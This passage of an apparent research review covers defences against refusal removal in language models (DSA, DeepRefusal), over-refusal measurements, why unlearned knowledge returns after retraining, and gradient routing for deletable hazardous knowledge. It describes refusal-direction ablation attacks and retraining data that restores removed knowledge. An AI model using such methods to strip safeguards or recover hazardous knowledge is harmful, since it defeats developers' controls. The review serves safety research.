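The most informative test of DSA removes the refusal direction instead of a set of neurons, a kind of damage that DSA training did not include. Xie and colleagues repeated this intervention on each trained model. The table shows how many of the 313 harmful requests each model answered.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, neurons removed | Qwen2.5-7B, direction removed | Llama-3.2-3B, neurons removed | Llama-3.2-3B, direction removed |
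|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 279 | 299 | 176 | 133 |
| Preference training | 245 | 295 | 22 | 55 |
| SafeNeuron | 183 | 295 | 20 | 113 |
| DSA | 9 | 289 | 7 | 17 |

DSA gave Qwen almost no protection against the removal of a single direction. The DSA-trained model had withstood the loss of thousands of neurons, but it complied with 92% of harmful requests after losing one direction, compared with 96% for the original model. Xie and colleagues call DSA "competitive" on this test, which is too generous for Qwen. The protection carried over to other methods of choosing which neurons to remove, with 9 and 4 harmful answers on two further tests, so the weakness appeared when a direction was removed instead of neurons.

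DSA most likely created many sources that share one direction, though the study didn't measure where the new neurons write. This would fit the training method, because the masked loss falls as soon as the remaining neurons supply enough of a signal that later layers already respond to. Writing to a new direction would help only if some later layer also learned to respond to it, so reusing the old direction is probably easier. The model would then have thousands of neurons that contribute to refusal, but they may all do so through a single direction.

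The new neurons might instead write to several directions that a later layer combines into one. Either way, refusal in this Qwen model would still pass through a single control.

The Llama result does not show that DSA created copies in separate directions, although it looks much better. With the direction removed, the original Llama complied with only 133 requests, so it still refused more than half of them. Either something outside that direction already supported refusal, or the estimated direction captured only part of the signal. Ordinary preference training, without masks, reduced the figure from 133 to 55, about two-thirds of the improvement DSA achieved. SafeNeuron, which aims for redundancy, reduced it only to 113.

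DSA's further reduction to 17 could come from additional directions, from a stronger version of whatever Llama already had outside the removed direction, or from a direction that was harder to estimate after retraining. Removing several directions together would help distinguish these explanations, as would Wollschläger and colleagues' proposed test of representational independence. The result can't establish what kind of model benefits, because it covers only two models, with one direction removed from each.

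The same question remains open for the other masking methods. Ying and colleagues state that they tested the removal of neurons, not interventions on directions. None of the six attacks tested in *NeuronGuard* removes a direction.

Training can also mask the refusal direction itself. DeepRefusal, a method presented in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), removes this direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens and trains the model to refuse anyway. Across four model families and six kinds of attack, including removal of the refusal direction, it lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 95%. The comparison with DSA suggests that a model learns to refuse without whichever component is removed during training.

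DeepRefusal estimates the refusal direction once, before training, because updating it during training gave unstable estimates. Refusal could therefore come to depend on a second direction instead, just as it could move to a new group of neurons under a fixed neuron mask. A model that still refuses after losing the first direction may have several usable directions or only a single replacement.

### A weak result with images

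DSA was less reliable in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images. Xie and colleagues tested it with harmful instructions written inside pictures and with sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe images. After damage, DSA reduced harmful compliance from 228 of 313 cases to 20 on the written instructions, but only from 243 to 231 on the unsafe images.

Damage explains little of that failure, since the undamaged DSA model already complied with 182 of the unsafe-image requests. The original LLaVA had complied with 283, so DSA had little refusal to spread across neurons. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that DSA depends on the model's initial safety training. They also trained only the language part of the model. Extra refusal neurons there can't help if the image-processing part doesn't pass on a clear sign that a picture is unsafe, though the study didn't test this explanation.

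Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, did much better than LLaVA. Training reduced its harmful compliance after damage from 169 to 10 on the unsafe images. The poor result is therefore specific to LLaVA or its earlier training, and doesn't mean that redundant refusal fails for images in general.

### What the extra protection costs

These studies measured over-refusal more directly than any other drawback, though some measured it better than others. Xie and colleagues used XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording. DSA raised wrongful refusals slightly, from 4.0% to 4.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 3.6% in Llama-3.2-3B. It also raised refusal of the unsafe prompts, from 76.5% to 99.5% in Qwen.

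Ying and colleagues used a cruder measure, searching the answers to 100 maths problems for typical refusal phrases. They found none in the three models they checked. Without the teacher, the same models produced such phrases on 27 to 73 of the problems, though they withstood damage at least as well. The teacher therefore does little for robustness but prevents a model from becoming safe by refusing nearly everything. *NeuronGuard* reports accuracy on ordinary tasks but no test of over-refusal.

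Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, suggest that redundancy itself may cause over-refusal. They compared three kinds of refusal training, none of which used masks. In Gemma-2-9B, two of them produced refusal circuits whose important parts all had effects of similar size, and these models wrongly refused 36.0% and 31.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. The third produced a more uneven circuit, and that model wrongly refused only 0.8%.

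The link between redundant refusal and over-refusal is plausible, and the small example shows how it could arise, but there is little evidence for it. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 59.6% of the harmless prompts after plain fine-tuning, although a single attention head dominated its refusal circuit. Parts with similar effects also can't necessarily replace one another. DSA's low over-refusal rates suggest that training on harmless requests can prevent over-refusal even when many neurons support refusal.

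Some models lost general ability. Mask2Shield lowered Gemma-7B's score on grade-school maths from 33% to 26% and Phi-4's from 90% to 88%, but raised the scores of several Qwen models.

All four methods also require access to the weights and a training run for each model. DSA retrained 74.88% of the parameters, which took 14.6 minutes and 61.1 GB of memory, and most Mask2Shield runs finished within an hour on one GPU. Neither method slows the finished model. The training takes modest compute at this scale, but a developer who changes three-quarters of a model's weights may have to repeat earlier safety tests and any analysis of the model's internal parts. None of the studies measured how much work that would take.

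The four studies also did not test whether redundant refusal is harder for a model's own developer to inspect or correct. Suppose a model starts to refuse legitimate questions about medicines. The developer might find and adjust the neurons responsible if there are only a few, but changing a few would have little effect if thousands contribute. Nguyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, since none of the three training methods they compared combined widely distributed refusal, undiminished general ability and refusal that a developer could correct with small edits. The DSA version of Qwen might be easier to correct than its neuron count suggests, because its developer could intervene on the same single direction that leaves it exposed to damage.

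## Why removed knowledge comes back after retraining

Unlearning often stops a language model from giving an answer without removing the answer from its weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, showed this with facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of historical events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. For every unlearning method that left other abilities mostly intact, accuracy on the remaining fifth returned to at least 88% of the original model's level. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for some of that accuracy, but most of the answers must still have been in the weights because the model couldn't have learned them from the retraining facts.

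Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been 1949. If an unlearning method really removes the date, the finished weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. Removal then requires that

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other.

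### Three explanations of fast relearning

If removed knowledge returns quickly during retraining, the unlearning may have missed a copy. Suppose two groups of neurons store the sport an athlete plays, and unlearning damages only one. The other may be too weak to produce the answer alone until retraining strengthens it.

Another possibility is that the knowledge had only one encoding, and unlearning suppressed its effect on the output without erasing the encoding. Retraining then only has to undo the suppression.

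Even if a fact has been removed, the model may rebuild it from related features. A model that has lost an athlete's sport but retains the name of his team has little to relearn, and may not even need retraining. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that models can often infer an unlearned fact from related ones, and proposes deleting enough of the supporting facts to block every such inference.

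| What survived | Effect of retraining on other deleted facts | Where the fact reappears | Speed compared with a model that never knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed copy | May restore it | In the part that unlearning missed | Faster |
| A suppressed encoding | Often restores it | In its old place, as the weights move back | Faster |
| Related features only | No effect, unless the model can infer it | Possibly somewhere new | Similar, if both models have those features |

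Only a missed copy involves redundant encoding. Speed alone can't distinguish it from a suppressed encoding, because both make relearning faster.

### Comparison with a model that never knew

If a model regains a removed fact in ten training steps, the fact may have survived the removal, or any similar model might learn it as quickly. The right comparison is a model that has the same general knowledge but never learned the fact.

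In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, which they call an oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division instead of Korean.

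Since all three models had nearly the same outputs, the bilingual model's advantage must come from something left in its weights. Its knowledge of English can't explain the advantage, because the oracle has that too. But what was left could be detailed knowledge of Korean, or only general features of the language that make the details easier to learn.

The result also suggests a remedy, which is to train a fresh network to copy the unlearned model. The copy learns the model's behaviour, but much of the hidden ability does not transfer. Lee and colleagues developed a version that needs less compute, in which they partly randomise the unlearned model's weights and then train it to recover its behaviour. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as strongly as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% as much compute.

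Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, gave versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model different training histories for invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Some versions learned the fact, others were trained on the same words without the connection between them, and others learned a wrong answer. Training on other facts then made the models partly forget. Versions that had once learned a fact needed about 0.69 fewer updates to restore it than versions trained only on the words. Learning a completely new fact took just under four updates, so the saving was about 18% of that. Having learned a wrong answer gave no clear advantage, so practice with the question probably doesn't explain the saving. Zhou didn't test deliberate unlearning or find where in the network a trace of the fact remained.

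An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than one that was never trained on the deleted data. *UNO* (2025) reports single-run tests with image generators. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the unlearned models regained the deleted class less readily than a model retrained without it, but on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, they regained the deleted attribute more readily. Missing knowledge can't explain the MNIST result, because the retrained model lacked the class too, so unlearning may have made the MNIST models harder to train.

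### How facts can return together

Retraining a network on some facts can restore others, even when the network has no spare copies of them. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves this for simple neural networks that store each association across many shared weights. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* explains that relearning a few associations after partial forgetting moves all the weights closer to their old values, which also improves the associations that weren't relearned.

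A linear example shows the effect. Let a network with weights *w* answer an input *x* with *w · x*, and take two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ of length 1, with *x*₁ *· x*₂ = ρ. Forgetting shifts the weights by a random amount *e*, which causes an error of *e · x*₂ on the second input. Relearning only the first input, with the smallest possible change to the weights, removes the part of *e* along *x*₁. The error on the second input becomes

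*e · x*₂ − ρ(*e · x*₁).

If the random shift is equally likely in every direction, the average squared error on the second input falls to 1 − ρ² times its earlier value. With ρ = 0.6, it falls to 64%, although nobody retrained the network on that input.

Whether relearning some associations restores the others also depends on how the network forgot them. Stone and Jupp (2008) proved in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that if the weights shrink towards zero instead of drifting randomly, relearning some associations makes the others worse. In the example, if the two correct answers are unrelated and vary equally around zero, the average squared error on the second input rises to 1 + ρ² times its value before relearning, or 136%. Yet shrinking every weight by the same proportion destroys no information, because scaling the weights back up would restore both answers. A test like Deeb and Roger's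 could therefore miss knowledge that remains in the shrunken weights, though these proofs concern networks far simpler than a language model.

### Concept pruning in 2024

In an early study, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) examined where removed concepts reappear after retraining. They fine-tuned three small models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to label names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked each model's neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labelling task.

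DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. The concept had also shifted between layers. The last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from layer 6 to layer 5, and in GPT-2 the responsive neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across the layers.

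Neurons that picked up the removed concept had tended to respond to similar concepts before. One DistilBERT neuron had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". During retraining it began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and by the end it responded to a mixture of old and new words. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose.

A suppressed encoding is a poor explanation for this recovery because pruning set the weights of the main neurons to zero. The surviving half may have contained weaker copies of the concept, or the model may have rebuilt it from related features. The study can't distinguish these explanations because the retraining data contained place names and the study didn't include a comparison model that had never learned them. The pruning was also a crude test. In DistilGPT2, removing the neurons most responsive to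 place names lowered the overall F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

### Logic networks with readable weights

It is hard to check whether a large language model's weights still contain a piece of knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks in which researchers can see this directly. Each network receives a list of true-or-false variables and decides whether they satisfy at least one of several clauses. A clause might require *x*₆, *x*₁₀, *x*₁₁ and *x*₁₅ all to be true.

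After training, the first layer's weights show the clauses. A "positive" neuron for a four-variable clause has large positive weights on those variables and raises the network's final score when all four are true. One neuron may do this for more than one clause. "Negative" neurons prevent false alarms by lowering the score when variables are true but don't complete any clause.

The team treated each clause as a concept and erased one or two clauses from each network using three methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause. The task-vector method trains the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the old one on data without the target clause. The team tuned each method until the network no longer recognised the target clause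 but still recognised the others.

They then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and counted a clause as recovered once a network recognised it 80% of the time. The table gives the median number of epochs to recovery in experiments with clauses that shared no variables, counting only the runs that recovered.

| Erasure method | Retrained on the target clause | Retrained on other clauses only | Retrained on all clauses |
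|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% never recovered) | 9 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) | 10 |
| Distillation | 17 | Never recovered | Never recovered |

The removed clause often returned even when the retraining data didn't contain it. This happened more often when clauses shared variables. In that case, all the task-vector networks recovered the clause after retraining on unrelated data, in a median of six epochs.

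The weights explain much of the difference between methods. The team measured the cosine distance (0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle) between each clause's weights before and after erasure. It was about 1 for distillation but at most 0.017 for gradient ascent and task vectors, so networks that had supposedly lost a clause through either of those two methods still had almost the same pattern of weights for it.

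Of these networks, the distilled one is the closest to a model that never learned the clause. It took 17 epochs to learn it, compared with 7 and 10 for the others. But it failed to learn the clause within 60 epochs when the data covered all the clauses, including this one. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new encoding does not easily accommodate another clause. If so, its slowness may come partly from how it stores the other clauses, and not only from lacking this one.

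Kodama and colleagues also checked whether retraining reversed the erasure or found a new route. For each neuron and clause, let *d*₀ be the difference in weights between the original and erased networks, and *d* the change during retraining. They split *d* into a part parallel to *d*₀ and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

parallel fraction = size of the parallel part / size of *d*.

A random change to four weights would give a fraction of about 0.42 on average. After task-vector erasure, retraining on unrelated clauses gave averages from 0.96 to 1.00. After gradient ascent, the averages were at least 0.98 for erased clauses, but some were as low as 0.77 for other clauses. The fraction doesn't show whether the weights moved back or moved further in the direction of the erasure, but the return of the clauses suggests that they moved back.

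These results are strong evidence that the knowledge persisted, but they don't show that the networks had extra copies. Suppose a single neuron detects a clause with three variables, with a weight of 1 on each, and fires when the total exceeds 2.5. Erasure lowers each weight to 0.8, so the total is only 2.4 and the neuron doesn't fire. The weights still point in the same direction, and raising each one to 0.84 brings the total to 2.52. The clause comes back after a tiny change even though it was single-sourced throughout, and deleting the neuron would have removed it. To look for copies, the team would have had to delete such neurons and see whether the clause still returned quickly.

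### Editing where a fact enters

If knowledge often remains in a network after the output is suppressed, editing the place where that knowledge enters the residual stream should help. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* with facts about athletes. In their account, certain MLP layers look up facts about the athlete and add them to the stream. Later attention heads and MLPs extract the requested fact and turn it into an answer.

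Methods that search for the components with the greatest effect on the output tend to find the extraction stage. Editing that stage can block one route to the answer but leave the fact in the residual stream, where other components can still use it.

Guo and colleagues edited two Gemma models and a Llama model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They edited either the lookup layers or the parts that output-based methods had selected, changing about the same number of parameters in each case. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after output-based edits, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

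Probes support this explanation. After output-based edits, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. Edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of the original sport. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers also gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

The relearning result comes from a single task. When the team changed the sport of every basketball player at once, relearning half of them hinted at the answer for the rest. On a broader set of facts, none of the edited models recovered any of the held-out half, wherever the edit was made. The study is good evidence that the location of an edit can matter, but not that every kind of knowledge has one lookup stage that a developer can find.

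### Predicting recovery

An internal test would be useful if it could predict which models will recover removed knowledge. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 models from which other researchers had tried to remove facts about fictitious authors. They asked each model questions that identified an author without giving the name. When a model didn't answer with the name, they used the Jacobian lens to estimate which words its intermediate activations favoured, and recorded whether part of the name ranked in the top ten.

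They scaled the result with two reference models:

score = (unlearned − never-trained) / (original − never-trained).

If the name appears for 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in the model that never learned about the authors, and 45% in the unlearned model, the score is (45 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.7. The median score across the 398 models was 0.69.

The team then retrained a sample of the models on some of the authors and tested them on others. After subtracting the recovery rate of the never-trained model, the team found that models with higher scores recovered more facts, but the rank correlation was only +0.35. The score was a better predictor of speed, and its correlation with the number of steps to recovery was −0.70. A broader score that also counted words from the answers had a correlation of +0.71 with the amount recovered when the team compared models within each unlearning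 method. Among models that had passed the standard test of forgetting, the ordinary score's correlation was only +0.18.

The score couldn't predict which individual facts would return. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a retrieval route that many facts share, and that retraining reopens it for all of them. This explanation fits a suppressed encoding better than a separate surviving copy of each fact, though the study doesn't directly compare the two.

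When the team trained models to lower the score, it also stopped being a good guide to how many facts would return. With the strongest penalty, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had apparently made the names harder for the test to detect.

The wording of the retraining data also affects how much removed knowledge comes back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to remove the names of fictitious authors from Llama 2 7B, then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. One set named the same authors and asked other things about them. The other asked for the names of different authors, in nearly the same wording as the deleted questions. The similarly worded questions restored the deleted names far more effectively. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient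 ascent, a few updates on these questions brought the names back, while the questions about the same authors restored nothing.

Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names themselves. Retraining on similar sentences restored the phrases, and the model then produced the names again. When the team paraphrased the questions first, unlearning suppressed the names more directly, and after 50 steps the same retraining no longer brought them back. A developer who screens later training data only for the deleted topic could therefore miss the data most likely to restore it.

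### What relearning speed can measure

The most direct test of where a trace lies comes from speech recognition. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. In models switched from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the model received scrambled audio. Yet these models relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French needed to learn it, and in 12.8% fewer than models switched from English to French.

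The team then exchanged layers between the adopted models and French-only ones. Exchanging the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound, reduced the relearning advantage most. Plantinga and colleagues write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the main text they say only that the exchange removed a significant fraction of it, so some of the trace may lie elsewhere. The adopted models probably kept low-level sound features that helped them relearn German, since their higher layers showed almost no trace of the language.

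If a model relearns removed knowledge faster than a suitable model that was never trained on it, something useful has survived in its weights. Relearning speed alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was stored redundantly, because one strong trace could help as much as several weak ones.

Deleting parts of a model before retraining it would better show whether the remaining trace of the knowledge has one source or several. Researchers could delete one suspected source from an unlearned model, retrain the model on half of a set of independent facts, and compare its performance on the other half with that of a never-trained model that had lost the same part. If the unlearned model no longer had an advantage, that part was probably the only important source of the trace. If it kept much of its advantage, researchers could delete other suspected sources separately and together. None of these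 studies ran this test on hazardous knowledge in a language model.

Storing hazardous knowledge in one place therefore makes deletion easier only if the developer removes the source itself. If unlearning merely weakens the source's effect on the output, even single-sourced knowledge can return within a few training steps.

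## Training knowledge and behaviour into parts that can be removed

Finding every source of a hazardous capability in a finished model is hard. Gradient routing avoids this search by choosing the capability's location before training. Developers reserve some weights for the capability, let examples labelled hazardous change only those weights, and delete the weights after training.

Data filtering, which removes hazardous text before training, is the simpler alternative and the usual standard of comparison. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. This cut the models' accuracy above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, while preserving useful abilities.

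Data filtering depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless, and removing everything it flags discards over 8% of the training data. The model still learns from any hazardous text that the filter misses. Filtering also makes the knowledge unavailable to every user of the model, including a laboratory that develops vaccines.

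### One labelled text and one unlabelled text

In an ordinary training step, the model predicts each next token, and the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error. The program uses these numbers, called gradients, to adjust every weight. Gradient routing changes which weights the program adjusts.

Suppose a model has a large shared part and a small reserved part, and is training on a paragraph about how viruses enter cells, labelled "virology". Both parts contribute to the predictions. The training program calculates gradients for all the weights but sets the shared part's gradients to zero, so only the reserved part learns from the paragraph.

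The next text is about vaccines, but nobody has labelled it. Both parts run again, and this time both can learn. After training, the developer sets every reserved weight to zero. This deletes what the reserved part learned from the two texts but keeps whatever the shared part learned from the unlabelled one.

The amount left behind depends on how much the reserved part had already learned. Let *s* and *r* be the contributions of the shared and reserved parts to a prediction that is correct when *s* + *r* = 1. The loss is ½(1 − *s* − *r*)², and each training step adds half of the remaining error, 1 − *s* − *r*, to the contribution of every trainable part.

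| Training text | *s* afterwards | *r* afterwards | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First labelled text | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second labelled text | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Third labelled text | 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Unlabelled text | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0 |

Deleting the reserved part leaves a contribution of 0.0625. If the developer had filtered out the three labelled texts and missed the fourth, the shared part would have started from an error of 1 and learned 0.5, eight times as much.

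Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call this effect absorption in *Gradient Routing*. In their account, the labelled examples create features in the reserved part that are also useful for related text. Those features help predict unlabelled examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. The order of the examples matters. If the unlabelled text had come first in the table, the shared part would have learned 0.5, as it would under filtering.

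The reserved part may also take a larger share of each update, although the shares in the table are equal. The gradient for a neuron's output weight is proportional to the neuron's activation. If the reserved neurons already respond more strongly to virology than the shared ones, the reserved weights will change more.

Absorption requires the reserved part to run on unlabelled text. An earlier method, DEMix, gives each kind of text its own expert, a separate block of neurons, and runs only one per layer at a time. Unlabelled hazardous text therefore goes to the general expert, which learns it while the expert for hazardous text is inactive. When Cloud and colleagues tried to remove one type of children's story from a small model, deleting the DEMix expert failed whenever some of those stories lacked labels.

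The general form of gradient routing allows finer control than switching learning on or off. Let *g*(*v*) be the gradient at some point *v* in the network's computation, which feeds into later points *u*. For each training example, the developer chooses a weight α for every connection, and the program calculates

*g*(*v*) = Σᵤ α(*v*, *u*) × *g*(*u*) × ∂*u*/∂*v*.

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 blocks that connection. The weights α don't change the predictions themselves, because they apply only during backpropagation.

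### The virology test of 2024

Cloud and colleagues first compared gradient routing with filtering on a model of 28 million parameters. They tried to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. When some of these stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed this ability more effectively than filtering did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of data routed.

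The effect could extend to words that had not been labelled. In a larger model, the team routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream, but that entry also came to favour Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento.

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those 640 neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss per token by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text.

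The team repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with 20 steps on two documents. Loss ended 0.03 above its original value on ordinary text and 0.18 above on virology text. A rise of 0.18 means that the model typically gives the right token about 17% less probability (*e*^−0.18 ≈ 0.83). The rise was still 0.17 when the 20 routed tokens were left out, so the model had lost more than those words.

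This was early evidence that routing could confine part of a subject using a few crude labels. The evidence that removal would last was weak, because relearning was tested with only two documents. The initial damage was also far too large for a usable model.

### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a variant called selective gradient masking, which reduced the damage. The 2024 method blocked gradients at the neurons' activations. Gradients pass through those activations to reach earlier layers, so the block disturbed learning elsewhere. It also let hazardous text change some of the shared weights that write to the residual stream. The newer method calculates all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before updating the weights.

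It sorts training text into three groups:

| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently hazardous | Shared and reserved | Reserved |
| Confidently harmless | Shared | Shared |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Shared and reserved | Shared and reserved |

During training, the shared part sometimes runs alone on harmless text, so it learns to work without the reserved part. Deleting the reserved part then causes much less disruption.

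The main test removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier assigned each article one topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million. The team reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each transformer block.

These labels contained natural errors, since an article on medicine or chemistry can also teach biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment.

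As intended, the masked model did worse on biology than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It had apparently learned some chemistry and medicine without learning as much of the biology in those articles. An analysis of individual tokens showed that its errors had risen across biology text, not just on a few words.

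The price was slower learning of everything else. An ordinary model could match the masked model's general performance with about 6% less compute.

The team then trained each model on equal parts biology text and other text until its loss on biology fell to an unfiltered model's level. For comparison, they included representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which retrains a finished model to corrupt its internal activity on hazardous text.

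| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model needed about two-thirds as much biology text to relearn the subject as the original training had contained, while the RMU model needed only about a tenth. The masked model was therefore close to learning biology from scratch. This is what one would expect if RMU had suppressed the knowledge and masking had confined most of it to the deleted weights.

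Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning may come from its slightly weaker general ability. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that they had stopped training early, at the same general performance. The two models matched in the later stages of relearning. Masking still did far better than RMU, but its small lead over weak filtering is doubtful.

### How much leaks into the shared part

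To measure absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, tried to remove the Spanish, and deliberately left some of it unlabelled. They expressed the Spanish that remained after deletion as an equivalent amount of ordinary training:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training.

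In one run, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144 ≈ 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every token the filter misses trains the model normally.

Larger models leaked less, across a range of 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of sizes, and all the models were far smaller than current commercial ones. Another limitation is that the team chose the unlabelled texts at random, so these texts resembled the labelled ones.

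The gradients partly support the proposed mechanism. With all routing switched off, Spanish text produced larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the shared weights. But the shared weights received updates of nearly the same size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size.

### GRAM and switchable modules

Deleting one reserved part produces a single model without the hazard. A developer may instead want to give virologists a model that knows virology and give everyone else the same model without that knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which make this possible with a removable module for each subject.

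Every MLP layer contains a large core, *E*₁, and several small modules, *E*₂ to *E*ₙ. For an input *h*, the layer outputs

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*),

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core always runs. To serve a model without virology, the developer sets the virology module's *m* to 0 in every layer.

When the network trains on a text labelled as virology, the core and the virology module run, and the module always learns. The rest of the network learns from only some of these texts, with a probability that the developer chooses. A lower probability isolates virology better but can make the complete model less competent at it. On general text, the core learns, and sometimes a randomly chosen module runs and learns with it, so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.

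Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters. The general data consisted of 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four other datasets, of about 40 million tokens each, covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module had 49.2 million parameters.

The experiments measured performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Even a model that has never seen a subject scores well above zero, because general language skill helps with any text. In a smaller test on children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on one excluded topic, and a GRAM model with the module for that topic turned off scored 0.61.

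At 800 million parameters, GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. This is a little surprising, because GRAM's shared weights learned from half of the labelled hazardous texts. Perhaps the modules, which ran on the same texts, had already reduced the errors that the shared weights would otherwise have learned from. GRAM also needed only one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five.

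The modules also worked in combination. With all four on, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on. Each module can be turned on or off independently, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

With accurate labels, a simpler method did about as well. It trains a base model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains a small adapter (a set of added weights) for each hazardous subject. The base model is never trained on text labelled hazardous, so removing an adapter is safe. But when Roland and colleagues switched on several adapters at once, performance fell in every subject.

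The methods differed most when half of the training data had no labels. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as general text, and the score on the removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM ran and trained all its modules on unlabelled text, and the score was 0.60. This difference is the best evidence so far that absorption can work on realistic technical subjects, but Roland and colleagues didn't test the mechanism directly.

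### What happens at larger scale

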